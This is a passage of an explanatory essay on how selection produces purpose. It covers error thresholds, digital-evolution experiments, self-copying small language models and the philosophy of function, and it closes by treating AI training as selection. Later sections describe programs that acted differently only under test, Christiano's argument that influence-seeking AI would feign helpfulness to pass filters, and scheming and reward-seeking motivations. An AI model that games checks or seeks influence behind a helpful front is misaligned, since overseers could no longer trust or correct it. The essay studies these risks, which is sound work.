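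- When rare chance reactions could produce new molecules, a new core occasionally formed. A compartment could pass it on, or lose it by dividing without including any of its molecules in one half.

Selection worked only in the version with chance reactions. In a population of 100 compartments, those with a certain large core grew faster and became the majority. The team then gave the compartments without that core a 1% growth advantage, and they became the majority instead.

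Heredity in these networks is limited because each core is either present or absent, so even ten independent cores would give only 1,024 types. New cores appeared in only 5 of 460 runs. The researchers doubted that such networks could keep producing novelty indefinitely, and acknowledged that no known chemistry of random chains has as many catalysts as the model needs.

*Systems protobiology* (2018) reported that both schools regard a self-sustaining network as necessary but not sufficient for the origin of life. The wider dispute continues, and *The hierarchical organization of autocatalytic reaction networks* (2022) still holds that the capacity to evolve came before genetic molecules.

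### How long a message selection can preserve

Ordered strings have their own limitation, which is that longer strings give more opportunities for error. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the consequences in 1971. Suppose a variant has L elements, such as the words of a note, and each has a probability u of being miscopied. The chance of a perfect copy is

(1 − u)ᴸ ≈ e^(−uL)

Let the variant leave s copies for every one that its rivals leave. Only a fraction e^(−uL) of those copies are perfect, so when the variant is rare, it gains share only if

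s e^(−uL) > 1

Taking logarithms gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

L < ln(s)/u

If u is 1%, a variant can have about 18 elements when s is 1.2 and about 230 when s is 10. The calculation assumes that a single error removes the whole advantage and that later errors never restore it.

This is the error threshold from the previous section, expressed as a length. At an error rate of 1% per word, an 18-word note comes out wrong just under one time in six, about the most that an advantage of 1.2 can offset. The variant becomes scarce well before it reaches this length limit. A 10-word note eventually makes up about 43% of the memory, a 15-word note 16%, and an 18-word note less than 1%.

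The formula also shows that accuracy matters much more than advantage. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% allows a message ten times as long, while raising s from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length. At the 1% rate, a 200-word note would have to leave more than seven times as many copies as its rivals to survive. This limit on length caused a problem for theories of life's origin. Cells use large proteins to copy DNA accurately, but they need long stretches of DNA to make those proteins. Early molecules were copied without such proteins, so they would seem to have been too short to carry the instructions for making them.

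Only harmful errors count towards the threshold. If an assistant copies "keep this note" as "retain this note", the wording changes but the request stays the same. A long message can therefore survive careless copying if many wordings work equally well. The threshold applies to anything copied piece by piece, including self-copying programs, self-copying language models, and traits that pass between deployed AI systems. As Thomas and colleagues pointed out, it does not apply to things that persist without being copied, though unstable things still fall apart.

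### Heredity from the surroundings

A process with no heredity of its own can sometimes get it from its surroundings. Suppose villagers light each new hearth with embers from a neighbour's and use the same kind of wood as that neighbour. Hearths copied from hot ones then tend to be hot too. If villagers mostly copy the hottest hearth, the average temperature rises from round to round. The villagers' habits supply both heredity and selection, even though the fire itself works as it did before.

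The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding. One of his examples, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), is a pond where single-celled microbes need oxygen from the surface. A cell sticks to a reed and its descendants form a mat, which eventually grows heavy and sinks. A cell from another mat may then settle on the empty reed. The reeds keep the mats separate, and because each mat starts from one cell, it resembles the mat that cell came from. Mats that last longer have more chances to send cells to empty reeds, so selection acts on whole mats even though they can't reproduce by themselves.

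Rainey also reported an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. In a control, they chose the 30 communities at random. After 35 rounds, green had taken over every control community because green cells grow slightly faster. Both strains survived in the selected communities because selection for yellow outweighed the green cells' advantage.

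At first, a community's offspring often differed from it in colour, because a small sample may contain too many cells of one strain. Rainey predicted that selection would make offspring resemble their parents more closely. Suppose one in ten of a typical community's offspring closely match its colour, and then a red mutant appears whose interactions with green cells raise this to half. Communities with the mutant should soon replace the others. In models where such interactions can evolve, offspring continue to resemble their parents even after the imposed selection stops. Heredity that at first depends on the surroundings can therefore become a property of the community itself, although the bacteria in this experiment had not yet shown this.

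The objection from Lean and colleagues applies here too. The researchers decided which communities would have offspring, so the experiment shows that a scaffold works once someone has built it. It doesn't show whether ponds and reeds often act as scaffolds.

Rainey extended the argument to people and their AI devices. He argued that if a law required parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's, each person and device together would become a unit of selection. He expected people to become dependent on the devices quickly. But selection on such pairs can act only once per human generation. The 35 rounds of selection that took the bacteria 70 days would take people about a thousand years, and the software would change many times in that time for other reasons.

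## Experiments in which self-copying programs arise and change

Programs reproduce much faster than people, and researchers can record every copy. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs evolve without anyone choosing among them. Ray started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. It found its own beginning and end, reserved a free block of memory, copied itself there and started again. Tierra's memory held about 60,000 instructions, and on Ray's laptop the program's descendants filled it to the permitted level in about two minutes.

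Ray built in mutation by having the system flip bits at random and occasionally make copying errors. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper removed programs, starting with those that were old or made many errors. The programs took turns on the processor. Each could write only to its own memory, but it could read and run other programs' code. Ray gave the programs no task and did not score them, so a program's fitness depended only on how well it copied itself and how long it lasted.

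### Parasites in Tierra

In Tierra, the first program marked the start of its copying routine with one short pattern and the end of its code with another. A single flipped bit could turn the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation located its end in the wrong place and copied only its first 45 instructions, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone. But when a program called a routine it lacked, Tierra searched nearby memory for the matching pattern and often found it in a neighbour. The short program then used the neighbour's routine to copy itself. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

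Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it soon died out, whereas the same parasite could live indefinitely among copies of the original program. Later, a parasite of 51 instructions got past the resistance. Ray tested fourteen other parasites of the same length, and none got past it.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray described other programs, called hyper-parasites, that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Some of their descendants could reproduce only next to their own kind, because each relied on a neighbour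 to pass control back to it. Cheaters only 27 instructions long then settled between these neighbours and captured control as it passed. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

Ray's settings affected what evolved. Giving every program an equal share of processor time favoured short programs, and small parasites multiplied. When he favoured long programs instead, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. But he had not written the parasites or the defences against them, and he had originally written the first program just to debug the simulator. At the end of one very long run, he found a program that copied three instructions instead of one on each pass through its copying loop, a technique programmers also use to save time.

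### Programs that copied slowly only when tested

In Avida, a similar system, programs also copy themselves, and they earn extra processor time by performing small calculations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how one of Avida's developers, Charles Ofria, tried to stop programs from getting faster at copying. He wanted to study how they evolve to withstand frequent mutations, and faster copying would have confused the results. So he made the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

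Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had given programs the same inputs in every test. The programs that now filled the population stopped copying when given those inputs and otherwise copied faster than their ancestors.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied at random, as they did in the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising because some programs randomly skipped the calculations that sped them up. A program that performed such a calculation half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. The system tested only new mutants, so a program that passed could multiply untested until its descendants mutated again. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

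Ofria's test worked like the manager's filter in the shared memory. It deleted mutants that were fast in the test, so mutants that were slow only during the test could spread. This holds whether or not such programs can be said to have a purpose.

We can't estimate from the story how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results and published 32 anecdotes selected from 90 submissions.

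### Self-copiers from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a program that someone had written to copy itself. The experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started instead with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random characters. The programming language had ten instructions, two of which copied a character. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one long program and cut it in half again. A running pair could overwrite any part of itself. The number of programs never changed, and there was no fitness function (a score that decides which programs multiply).

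A program that copies itself over its partner needs only 17 doublings to fill the memory, so a takeover looks sudden.

It is hard to recognise a self-copier by reading its code, because it may occupy only part of a program or need several steps to make a copy. The team therefore looked for its effect on the whole memory, using a measure they called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = H − K/n

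Here H is the Shannon entropy, the average information per character in bits when each character is considered separately. K is the length of the shortest possible description of the whole text, and n is the number of characters. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so the team used the text's compressed size instead.

If the characters are random, H is 8 bits and compression saves nothing, so K/n is also 8 and the measure is zero. If the memory instead contains only copies of one program with 64 different characters, H is still 6 bits, but the compressed file stores the program only once, so K/n is close to zero and the measure is close to 6.

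In one run the team checked this measure by giving each of the 8 million characters a label that stayed with it when it was copied. When the measure jumped, most labels disappeared and a few spread through the memory. The labels also let the team trace the first self-copier to a single program, around epoch 2,355.

Self-copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. To test whether they had been present by chance from the start, the team did another 1,000 runs of only 128 epochs and found three takeovers. When the team planted a working self-copier at the start of such short runs, it took over in 22% of them. Many copiers fail because a partner overwrites them before they can spread. If self-copiers that arise by chance do about as well as the planted one, three takeovers suggest that about 14 of the 1,000 short runs began with one, far too few to account for the 400 takeovers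 in the long runs.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most self-copiers arose because programs rewrote themselves and one another, rather than through random mutation. Takeovers were about as common without mutation, and they occurred in roughly half the runs when the team also fixed the order in which programs met.

### Copying and calculating in the same program

The programs in *Computational Life* had no assigned task. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave similar programs arithmetic to do. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the programs into 32 groups and assigned each group a polynomial, a formula made from powers of a number x. Before pairing, the computer tested each program on three values of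 x. Programs that failed had a 30% chance of being paired, and programs that passed had a much higher chance. Passing gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but the program still had to do the copying.

Over a million epochs, self-copying and correct calculation consistently emerged together, though at first copying interfered with calculating. The earliest self-copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the programs solved fewer polynomials. Self-copiers that used a single instruction to copy a whole block of memory later replaced them. These needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, which left room for arithmetic, and the number of solved polynomials rose.

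The compact copiers also survived mutations better, so they still took over when the team removed the arithmetic tasks, though more slowly.

The team then removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives from the language. With the tasks in place, compact copiers still evolved, using a loop that copied one byte at a time. Without the tasks, the change to the second kind of copier was still incomplete after ten million epochs. Selection's reaching compact copying by a second route when the first was unavailable is a form of plasticity, one of the two marks of goal-directed behaviour. The evidence for persistence is weaker because the team removed the instruction from the start, rather than from a population that already depended on it.

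Selection also needed a supply of useful variants. When the groups were isolated, they solved only the simplest type of polynomial. When one pairing in twenty could involve a program from any group, solutions to easier problems spread and became starting points for solving harder ones.

As in Avida, some programs behaved differently when tested. The team made programs less likely to be paired the longer they took to reach the right answer in the test. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that stopped early in the test but kept running when paired, when they needed the time to copy themselves. They could do this because one storage slot held x, which was usually not zero, during the test and always held zero during pairing. Across 800 runs, this behaviour became more common as the team increased the penalty for slowness. These programs were saving time rather than escaping deletion, but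 the evidence for them includes counts, not just an anecdote.

### Small language models that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze (2026) asked whether language models can evolve too. Models can't evolve if their files are copied exactly, because no new variants arise. Hintze therefore experimented with very small models that copied themselves imperfectly.

In one experiment, 100 models each received the same amount of computing. The first model was a poor copier by design, and only 5.5% of its offspring were identical to it. After 16 generations, the figure was 92%. The population had nearly died out in the first three generations after the start, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. Two mutations explain the recovery, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

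Better copying also reduced the variation available to selection. A hundred offspring included about 94 new variants at the start and only eight at the end. Hintze noted that a language model, unlike any organism, could reduce its error rate to zero, which may limit how far such models evolve.

A population selected for speed alone died out. In generation 17, a model that could no longer make working copies was so fast that it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population ended in the next generation.

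Hintze also followed single lines of descent that carried extra material. One line, which he selected for efficient and accurate copying, reduced the resources it needed to copy itself more than 20,000-fold, while a story it carried lost its title and two-fifths of its length. In another line, 26 of 100 stored facts changed within 300 steps. A third line, selected only for its score in a simple game, reached a perfect score, but an early mutation had doubled the resources it needed to make a copy. So even the copying process can get worse if selection doesn't favour efficient copying.

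These results come from one surviving population and a few lines of descent, and the models were tiny compared with commercial ones. A large model could in principle reproduce by training a new model on text it has written, but Hintze found this technically and economically infeasible for now.

### Did the experimenters build in the result?

In these experiments, programs acquired traits that helped them or their copies survive, without anyone intending it. All the experiments took place in worlds that allowed copying and had limited memory or computing, so a sceptic could object that the researchers built worlds where this was bound to happen.

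The objection is weakest for Ofria's experiment. He controlled the world completely and tried to prevent faster copying, but programs that copied faster still evolved twice, passing his test in a different way each time. For the other experiments, we can check what happens when researchers remove some of what they supplied.

*Computational Life* showed that selection can begin without a hand-written copier. Avida doesn't need one either. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015) studied self-copiers that arose there through random assembly, though they did so only rarely. Mutation isn't needed either, at least to start copying.

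The programming language matters more. Ray designed a special one for Tierra because he thought that almost any change to ordinary machine code would break a program, so such programs could not evolve much. He was too pessimistic about short programs, since Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copiers also arose in the machine code of two real processors, the Z80 and the Intel 8080.

But they saw no self-copiers arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can express any computation. The shortest self-copier they could write in it took 60 bytes. They then devised a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but still found none after billions of program runs. Any particular string of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10⁶⁰ tries, although other strings would presumably work too. When the team planted a self-copier in either version, it often took over quickly. The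 objection is therefore partly right, because the researcher's choice of language largely determines whether copying ever begins.

In all of these experiments, space or computing was limited and copying was possible, so they can't show how often such conditions occur where nobody has arranged them. Ray ran Tierra only on a simulated computer because he thought that self-copying programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses or worms, whose changing code would make them hard to eradicate.

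## What kind of purpose selection produces

In Avida, the programs that got past Ofria's first test stopped copying when they received the test's inputs, and it is tempting to say that they did this in order to survive. That could mean any of three things:

- The trait is there because of what it does. Programs that stopped during the test escaped deletion, which explains why there came to be so many of them.
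- The behaviour reaches the same outcome despite disturbances. It shows persistence and plasticity, as a homing torpedo does.
- Something represents the outcome and uses the representation to plan, like a saboteur who wants a bank to fail.

These programs have a purpose only in the sense that selection explains why they have the trait. When Ofria varied the inputs, a program that relied on them could not switch to another method, and nothing in its code represented survival.

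A chain letter illustrates the differences. Suppose a paper letter contains a promise of good luck for anyone who photocopies it twenty times and posts the copies to friends, and a threat of bad luck for anyone who throws it away.

### A trait that is there because of what it does

If chain letters with a threat lead to more copies than those without one, most letters in circulation will eventually contain a threat. The threat is in a reader's letter because it got earlier readers to copy theirs. Its effect on the current reader comes too late to explain why it is there.

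The philosopher Garson (2016) discussed the same puzzle about zebras in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*. Zebras' stripes seem to deter biting flies, and the puzzle is how that effect can explain why zebras have stripes. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it, so the effects that matter are past ones. Stripes kept flies off earlier zebras, those zebras left more offspring than plainer ones, and today's zebras inherited the stripes.

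Defining functions by their history also separates them from accidental benefits. Noses help people breathe and hold up their glasses, but only the breathing helps explain why people have noses. This definition also allows for malfunction. A broken arm still has the functions of an arm, because the break does not change its history. Likewise, the threat in a chain letter still has its function when it is too smudged to read.

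The theory grew out of a simpler idea. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's effects can explain why it exists (Roloff 2023, *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*). Ruth Millikan started from a similar idea, that a thing's function is whatever earlier things like it did that helped produce it. But this definition gives functions to too many things. Rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea, and water evaporates from the sea to make more rain, yet few people would say that rain's function is to make rain. A fire would have functions too, since its heat lights the wood that keeps it burning.

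In 1984 Millikan therefore added a copying requirement. One thing is a copy of another if it would have been different had the original been different. Your left arm is not a copy of your parents' arms, because you would still have been born with it if both of them had lost theirs in childhood. But your genes are copies of theirs, and in Millikan's theory an arm gets its functions through the genes that build it. The copying requirement rules out rain but not the Earth's orbit, since the planet's position and speed this year depend on its position and speed last year. So Millikan also required selection. Roughly, earlier things with the trait must have produced the effect more often than things without it, and this must help explain why the present thing exists.

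Karen Neander wrote her 1991 version, quoted in *Function, persistence, and selection* (Bourrat, 2021), specifically for organisms. In it, an organ's function is what earlier organs of its type did that raised their bearers' inclusive fitness and so led selection to favour the genes for those organs. Inclusive fitness counts help to relatives as well as offspring. A worker bee's sting can therefore have the function of defending the hive, although stinging does not usually give the worker offspring of her own.

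Some philosophers think that the right sort of feedback loop can create functions without selection. If so, a self-reinforcing process could have functions even if it had never competed with another process. But these philosophers have to explain why biologists do not ascribe functions to candle flames and hurricanes, which also sustain themselves.

Functions are the easiest kind of purpose for selection to produce, because they require only a few rounds of selection for the effect. The trait doesn't have to become common. About 1% of male ruffs, a wading bird, look like females, and Garson holds that their unusual features still have functions. But he doubts that selection explains why a particular zebra has stripes, because that depends on what the zebra inherited and how it developed. Similarly, selection explains why so many chain letters contain a threat, but a particular letter contains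 one because somebody photocopied the previous letter.

### Hard rocks on a beach

Garson thinks Millikan was wrong to require copying. His main example is the synapse, a connection through which one nerve cell signals to another. Synapses compete but do not reproduce. In experiments in the 1960s, researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens, and over the next few months most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. In other kittens they covered both eyes, and the neurons went on responding to both, so lack of use alone was not enough to remove connections. In the first group, the synapses that served the open eye must therefore have driven out the others.

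Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have gained the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because doing so preserved them. On his generalized theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Differential retention means that some things last longer than others. He argues that this definition handles accidents, explanation and malfunction as well as the older one does, so anyone who accepted the older theory for those reasons should accept his.

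Roloff replies that survival explains less than copying does, because a synapse that outlasts its rivals does not make more synapses like itself. The synapse also survives as a whole, with nearly all its properties, so its survival explains why it is still here but not why any one of its traits became common. He would trace the synapse's function to the brain mechanism that strengthens successful connections, since that mechanism did evolve by copying.

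The best-known objection, from Justine Kingsbury, concerns rocks on a beach. The waves wear away the soft rocks and leave the hard ones. Because the hard rocks lasted longer due to their hardness, the generalized theory seems to give hardness the function of resisting erosion. But nobody thinks a rock has malfunctioned when it crumbles.

Garson answered that scattered rocks are not a population, because how long one rock lasts doesn't affect the others. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that grind against one another in the waves, so that the hard ones help wear down the soft ones. To exclude the pile, Garson borrowed a measure from the philosopher John Matthewson, the number of pairs that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, so the pyramid scores 0.4. Synapses competing for a single muscle fibre score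 close to 1, since the success of one means the failure of all the others.

But Roloff points out that three rocks that all touch one another also score 1. In an example from Brandon Conley, any number of rocks would score 1 if a machine shook them hard enough.

In 2024 Garson changed the definition of a population. Its members must now be of the same type, and each one's use of a common resource must affect the others' chances by affecting their ability to use it. Two mice racing for one food pellet qualify, but rocks in a shaker do not, because they grind each other down without using anything up.

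This excludes the rocks, but it also excludes clear cases of selection. Lewontin's two strains of bacteria, growing in more broth than they can use, do not affect each other's access to food. Bourrat used this example against an earlier version of Garson's theory, and it counts against the new one too. Whatever makes one strain divide faster would have no function while food was plentiful and would gain one when food ran short, even though it had been spreading for the same reason all along. Garson defends his choice by arguing that interactions are facts about the world, whereas a biologist who defines a population by drawing a line on a map could have drawn it elsewhere. That is a good reason to prefer interactions to lines on maps, but it does not show that functions depend on shared resources.

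The new definition also lets in things that Garson wants to keep out. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps, which smooth bearings do more often than rough ones. If each gap holds only one bearing at a time, the bearings compete for gaps, and the definition gives their smoothness a function. Dussault (2026), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition*, criticizes the requirement that members be of the same type. Different species often compete for the same food, and he argues that the requirement either arbitrarily excludes such competition or, on a more principled reading, lets it create functions. He would instead tie functions to selection for some service that a thing performs.

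Bourrat would grant the rocks a very weak function. He proposes measuring how much adaptation selection has produced, perhaps with the Price equation, and treating function as a matter of degree. A heart would score high and a rock low, because survival without copying can produce so little adaptation. Awkwardly, this means that a crumbling rock malfunctions a little. But it rightly distinguishes rocks from hearts by how much adaptation selection has built up, rather than by whether the members of a group share a resource.

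### Reasons that nobody has thought of

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since its foster parents will then give it all the food they bring, but the chick doesn't know it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. He thinks they are real even if nobody has ever represented them, and that biologists discover them rather than make them up. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he distinguished between asking why in the sense of how something came about and in the sense of what it is for. Selection begins with processes that are not for anything and can produce things about which both questions make sense.

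Asking what a thing is for can also lead to discoveries. Someone who asks this about chain letters might guess that successful ones set a deadline, because readers who put off copying tend to forget. They could then check this guess against a collection of old letters. The guess could be right even if no writer had ever thought about forgetful readers.

Godfrey-Smith distrusts descriptions of evolution as a contest between agents with agendas and strategies. In 2009 he accused biologists who use them of "Darwinian paranoia". According to *Agential thinking*, Dennett called this a brilliant propaganda stroke against a useful way of thinking, and complained that Godfrey-Smith had not supported it with illuminating examples or an extended argument.

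Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) describes two attitudes to talk of goals and agents in evolution. Some see it as mere anthropomorphism, others as a natural and justifiable way to reason about evolution and its products. Okasha argues that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, which means that its traits evolved to serve one overall goal, usually its own fitness.

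Organisms usually meet this condition, but mice that carry a stretch of DNA called the t-haplotype are an exception. A male mouse normally passes each of his two copies of a gene to half his offspring, but a male with one copy of the t-haplotype passes it to at least nine-tenths of them. Males with two copies, however, are sterile. The purpose we would attribute to a mouse carrying the t-haplotype therefore depends on whether we consider that stretch of DNA or the rest of its DNA.

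A chain letter has a single purpose as long as people photocopy it, because all its lines then spread or disappear together. If people retype it and keep only the parts they like, each line spreads or disappears on its own. A gripping story about a lottery winner may then spread without the instruction to copy, and the letter as a whole no longer has a single purpose.

Okasha is more sceptical about treating natural selection itself as an agent. The manager of the shared memory came close to doing this when the return of the "keep" notes looked to her like evasion. The notes were competing with one another for space and had no common goal.

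Even when an organism has unity of purpose, treating it as an agent may be only a helpful comparison. *Concepts of agency in biology (Okasha 2023)* explains that describing organisms as if they were agents leaves open whether they really have the attributes of agency.

### Holding to an outcome and planning for one

A threat can have a function without making the letter good at overcoming obstacles. Suppose some readers have no photocopier, so they make no copies of the original letter. A longer version adds, "If you have no photocopier, write it out five times by hand." This version can reach the same outcome by two routes, so it has a little plasticity.

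But the extra line has a cost, because some readers give up on a longer letter. Say that a reader with a photocopier makes 1.5 copies of the short letter on average but only 1.35 of the long one, and that a reader without a photocopier makes none of the short letter and 0.6 of the long one. If p is the share of readers with photocopiers, the long letter spreads faster when

1.35p + 0.6(1 − p) > 1.5p

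which is true when p is below 80%. If 90% of readers have photocopiers, the short letter takes over and the plasticity disappears. Selection produces goal-directed behaviour only if the obstacle comes up often enough to repay the cost of dealing with it, and only if some variant already deals with it.

The long letter also handles just one obstacle. A thermostat needs no separate instruction for each kind of disturbance, because it measures the temperature itself. For selection to produce behaviour this flexible, the system has to detect the outcome, or something that usually goes with it, and adjust its behaviour in response. A bacterium swimming up a food gradient does this by sensing how much food there is, but a letter cannot detect how many copies of it exist.

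To act on a represented goal, a system must also predict what would happen if it did various things, including things it has never tried, and choose the action whose predicted result best fits the goal. Brains that can do this take a lot of energy to build and run, so selection favors them mainly when circumstances change too fast, or differ too much from one day to the next, for it to produce a ready-made response to each.

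The essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* illustrates this with a passage from a post about mesa-optimizers, which are AI systems that training has turned into planners. Evolution first gave animals fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Later it gave them drives, such as hunger, and left them to work out how to satisfy those drives in their current situation. A hungry person can work out how to get a slice of Swiss cheese from a fridge, even though no ancestor of ours ever gained an advantage from doing so.

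Selection can thus give an animal a real goal, but the goal is to eat, not to leave descendants. Selection favoured hunger because eating usually went along with survival and reproduction, and the animal did not need to have any idea of either.

### Where the purpose stops

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, took up this gap in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argued that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds steered people towards sugar and fat, which were scarce and vital. In rich countries calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, but taste buds have not changed, so ice cream tastes wonderful to us, with more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate.

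Carrying out adaptations is different from maximising fitness, even with limited information, because the two descriptions lead to different predictions. A biologist will cite fitness to explain why people have taste buds. But LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. People on such a diet do not report this.

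Better information does not make people want only what helps them reproduce. Someone who knows what ice cream does to the body may still want it, and many people who know how to have more children use contraception.

The chain letter has the same problem once people send it by email. Suppose spam filters delete nine out of ten messages that threaten bad luck. A letter with the threat that used to lead to 1.5 copies now leads to 0.15, while a letter without it might still lead to 0.9. On the selected-effects theory, the threat still has the function of getting the letter copied, because its history hasn't changed, even though it now reduces copying. The line about writing the letter out by hand doesn't help, because it only deals with missing photocopiers. A version without the threat could take over, but somebody would have to write one first.

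Only the people in this story have represented goals. A frightened reader may work out that a filter is blocking her emails, reword the message and phone her friends to tell them to look out for it. This is much more resourceful than anything in the letter. But her goal is to avoid bad luck, not to spread the letter, so she will delete it if she learns that nothing happens to people who do.

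## Competition for influence inside a model during training

When a chain letter spreads, only its readers can understand what is happening, and they may not care whether it continues. In an AI system, understanding can be part of what is selected. Developers train a neural network, the kind of program behind a chatbot, by adjusting a huge number of internal settings called weights until its outputs score well. Whatever helps produce high-scoring outputs tends to survive the adjustments. In a capable enough network, that could include an understanding of how the scoring works and what follows from a good score.

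### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano described where this might lead in 2019, in the second half of *What failure looks like*. He started from policies, which are rules for deciding what to do in each situation. The argument runs:

1. Training searches through a great many policies and keeps refining those that do well on an objective the developers have chosen.
2. As AI improves, the search will probably reach policies that understand the world in detail and can adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals.
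3. Some of these policies may seek influence. They would also score well, because developers refine and deploy what scores well, so a good score is a way to get influence.
4. High scores therefore don't distinguish influence-seekers from policies that simply do what the developers want.

Developers could try to filter out influence-seekers by favouring systems that seem helpful and straightforward. Christiano argued that seeming helpful and straightforward would then be the best way to gain influence. A careless test could make things worse, since influence-seekers would exploit whatever standard it used. The Avida programs that copied slowly only during Ofria's test passed it this way without understanding it.

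Christiano compared such filters to immune systems, which work only while they have some advantage in knowledge over what they suppress. If AI systems come to outthink people, the filters will have to be AI systems too, and the same pressure will act on them. Until then, he expected influence-seeking systems to make themselves useful and look harmless. They would stop doing so only once society depended on automation too heavily to recover from a widespread failure.

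He wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce such policies. He was worried because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He was partly reassured because training modifies successful policies gradually, so a policy might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But if it still understood the intended goal imperfectly at that point, a little more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a little more understanding of the goal. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

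The third step of the argument requires planning, because the policy has to work out that behaving well now will bring influence later. The "keep" notes in the shared memory gained influence over the assistants without any planning. Evidence that training strengthens an influence-seeking pattern therefore doesn't show that the pattern plans.

### Motivations that would score well

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more general account called the behavioural selection model. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect what the AI does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it leads to gets selected. Under this model, one can therefore predict an AI's motivations by asking which ones would lead to behaviour that training favours.

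Suppose the invented company trains its invoicing model with rewards. A grader, which is a program that scores outputs, compares each total the model enters with the company's database and gives one point for a match. The intended motivation, entering what the supplier is owed, would do well. So would three others that the behavioural selection model predicts:

- Reward-seeking: the model enters whatever it expects the grader to mark correct.
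- Scheming: the model wants something else, such as control over payments next year, and enters the right totals because developers would retrain or replace a model that scored badly.
- A patchwork of habits: the model copies the number at the bottom right, adds tax for certain suppliers, and so on. Together the habits give the right totals, although none of them aims at a high score.

If the database is always right, all four motivations can earn full marks. If one in a hundred of its totals is wrong, the intended motivation earns 0.99 points per invoice, while a reward-seeker that has learned the errors earns 1. If the shares of these two motivations followed the round-by-round replicator equation, reward-seeking would go from 1% to 50% in about 460 rounds. A schemer that had learned the same errors would gain on the intended motivation just as fast.

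Reward-seeking and scheming score equally well here, so selection favors neither. The outcome depends on which arises first in training and on whether the extra reasoning that scheming requires interferes with the task. The selection model narrows the range of likely motivations, but predicting which one will emerge requires further assumptions.

### Reinforcement as selection among actions

The invoice calculation assumed that rewards change shares the way selection does. This can be proved for simple kinds of learning. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin connected learning to selection in their 1997 paper *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*.

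Their learner chooses action i with probability pᵢ and receives a payoff uᵢ between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability of that action by αuᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where α is a small step size, and cuts the probability of every other action j by αuᵢpⱼ. So pᵢ rises when the learner takes action i and falls when it takes another. Weighting each change by how often it happens gives the expected change:

E(Δpᵢ) = αpᵢuᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − αpᵢΣⱼ≠ᵢpⱼuⱼ = αpᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

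Here ū is the average payoff. This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of shares and payoffs in place of fitness. When the learning steps are small, a learner that tries one action at a time behaves, on average, like a population that contains all the actions at once.

Neural networks usually compute a score yᵢ for each action, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

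pᵢ = e^(yᵢ)/Σⱼe^(yⱼ)

When the logits change, the probabilities change at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(dyᵢ/dt − Σⱼpⱼdyⱼ/dt)

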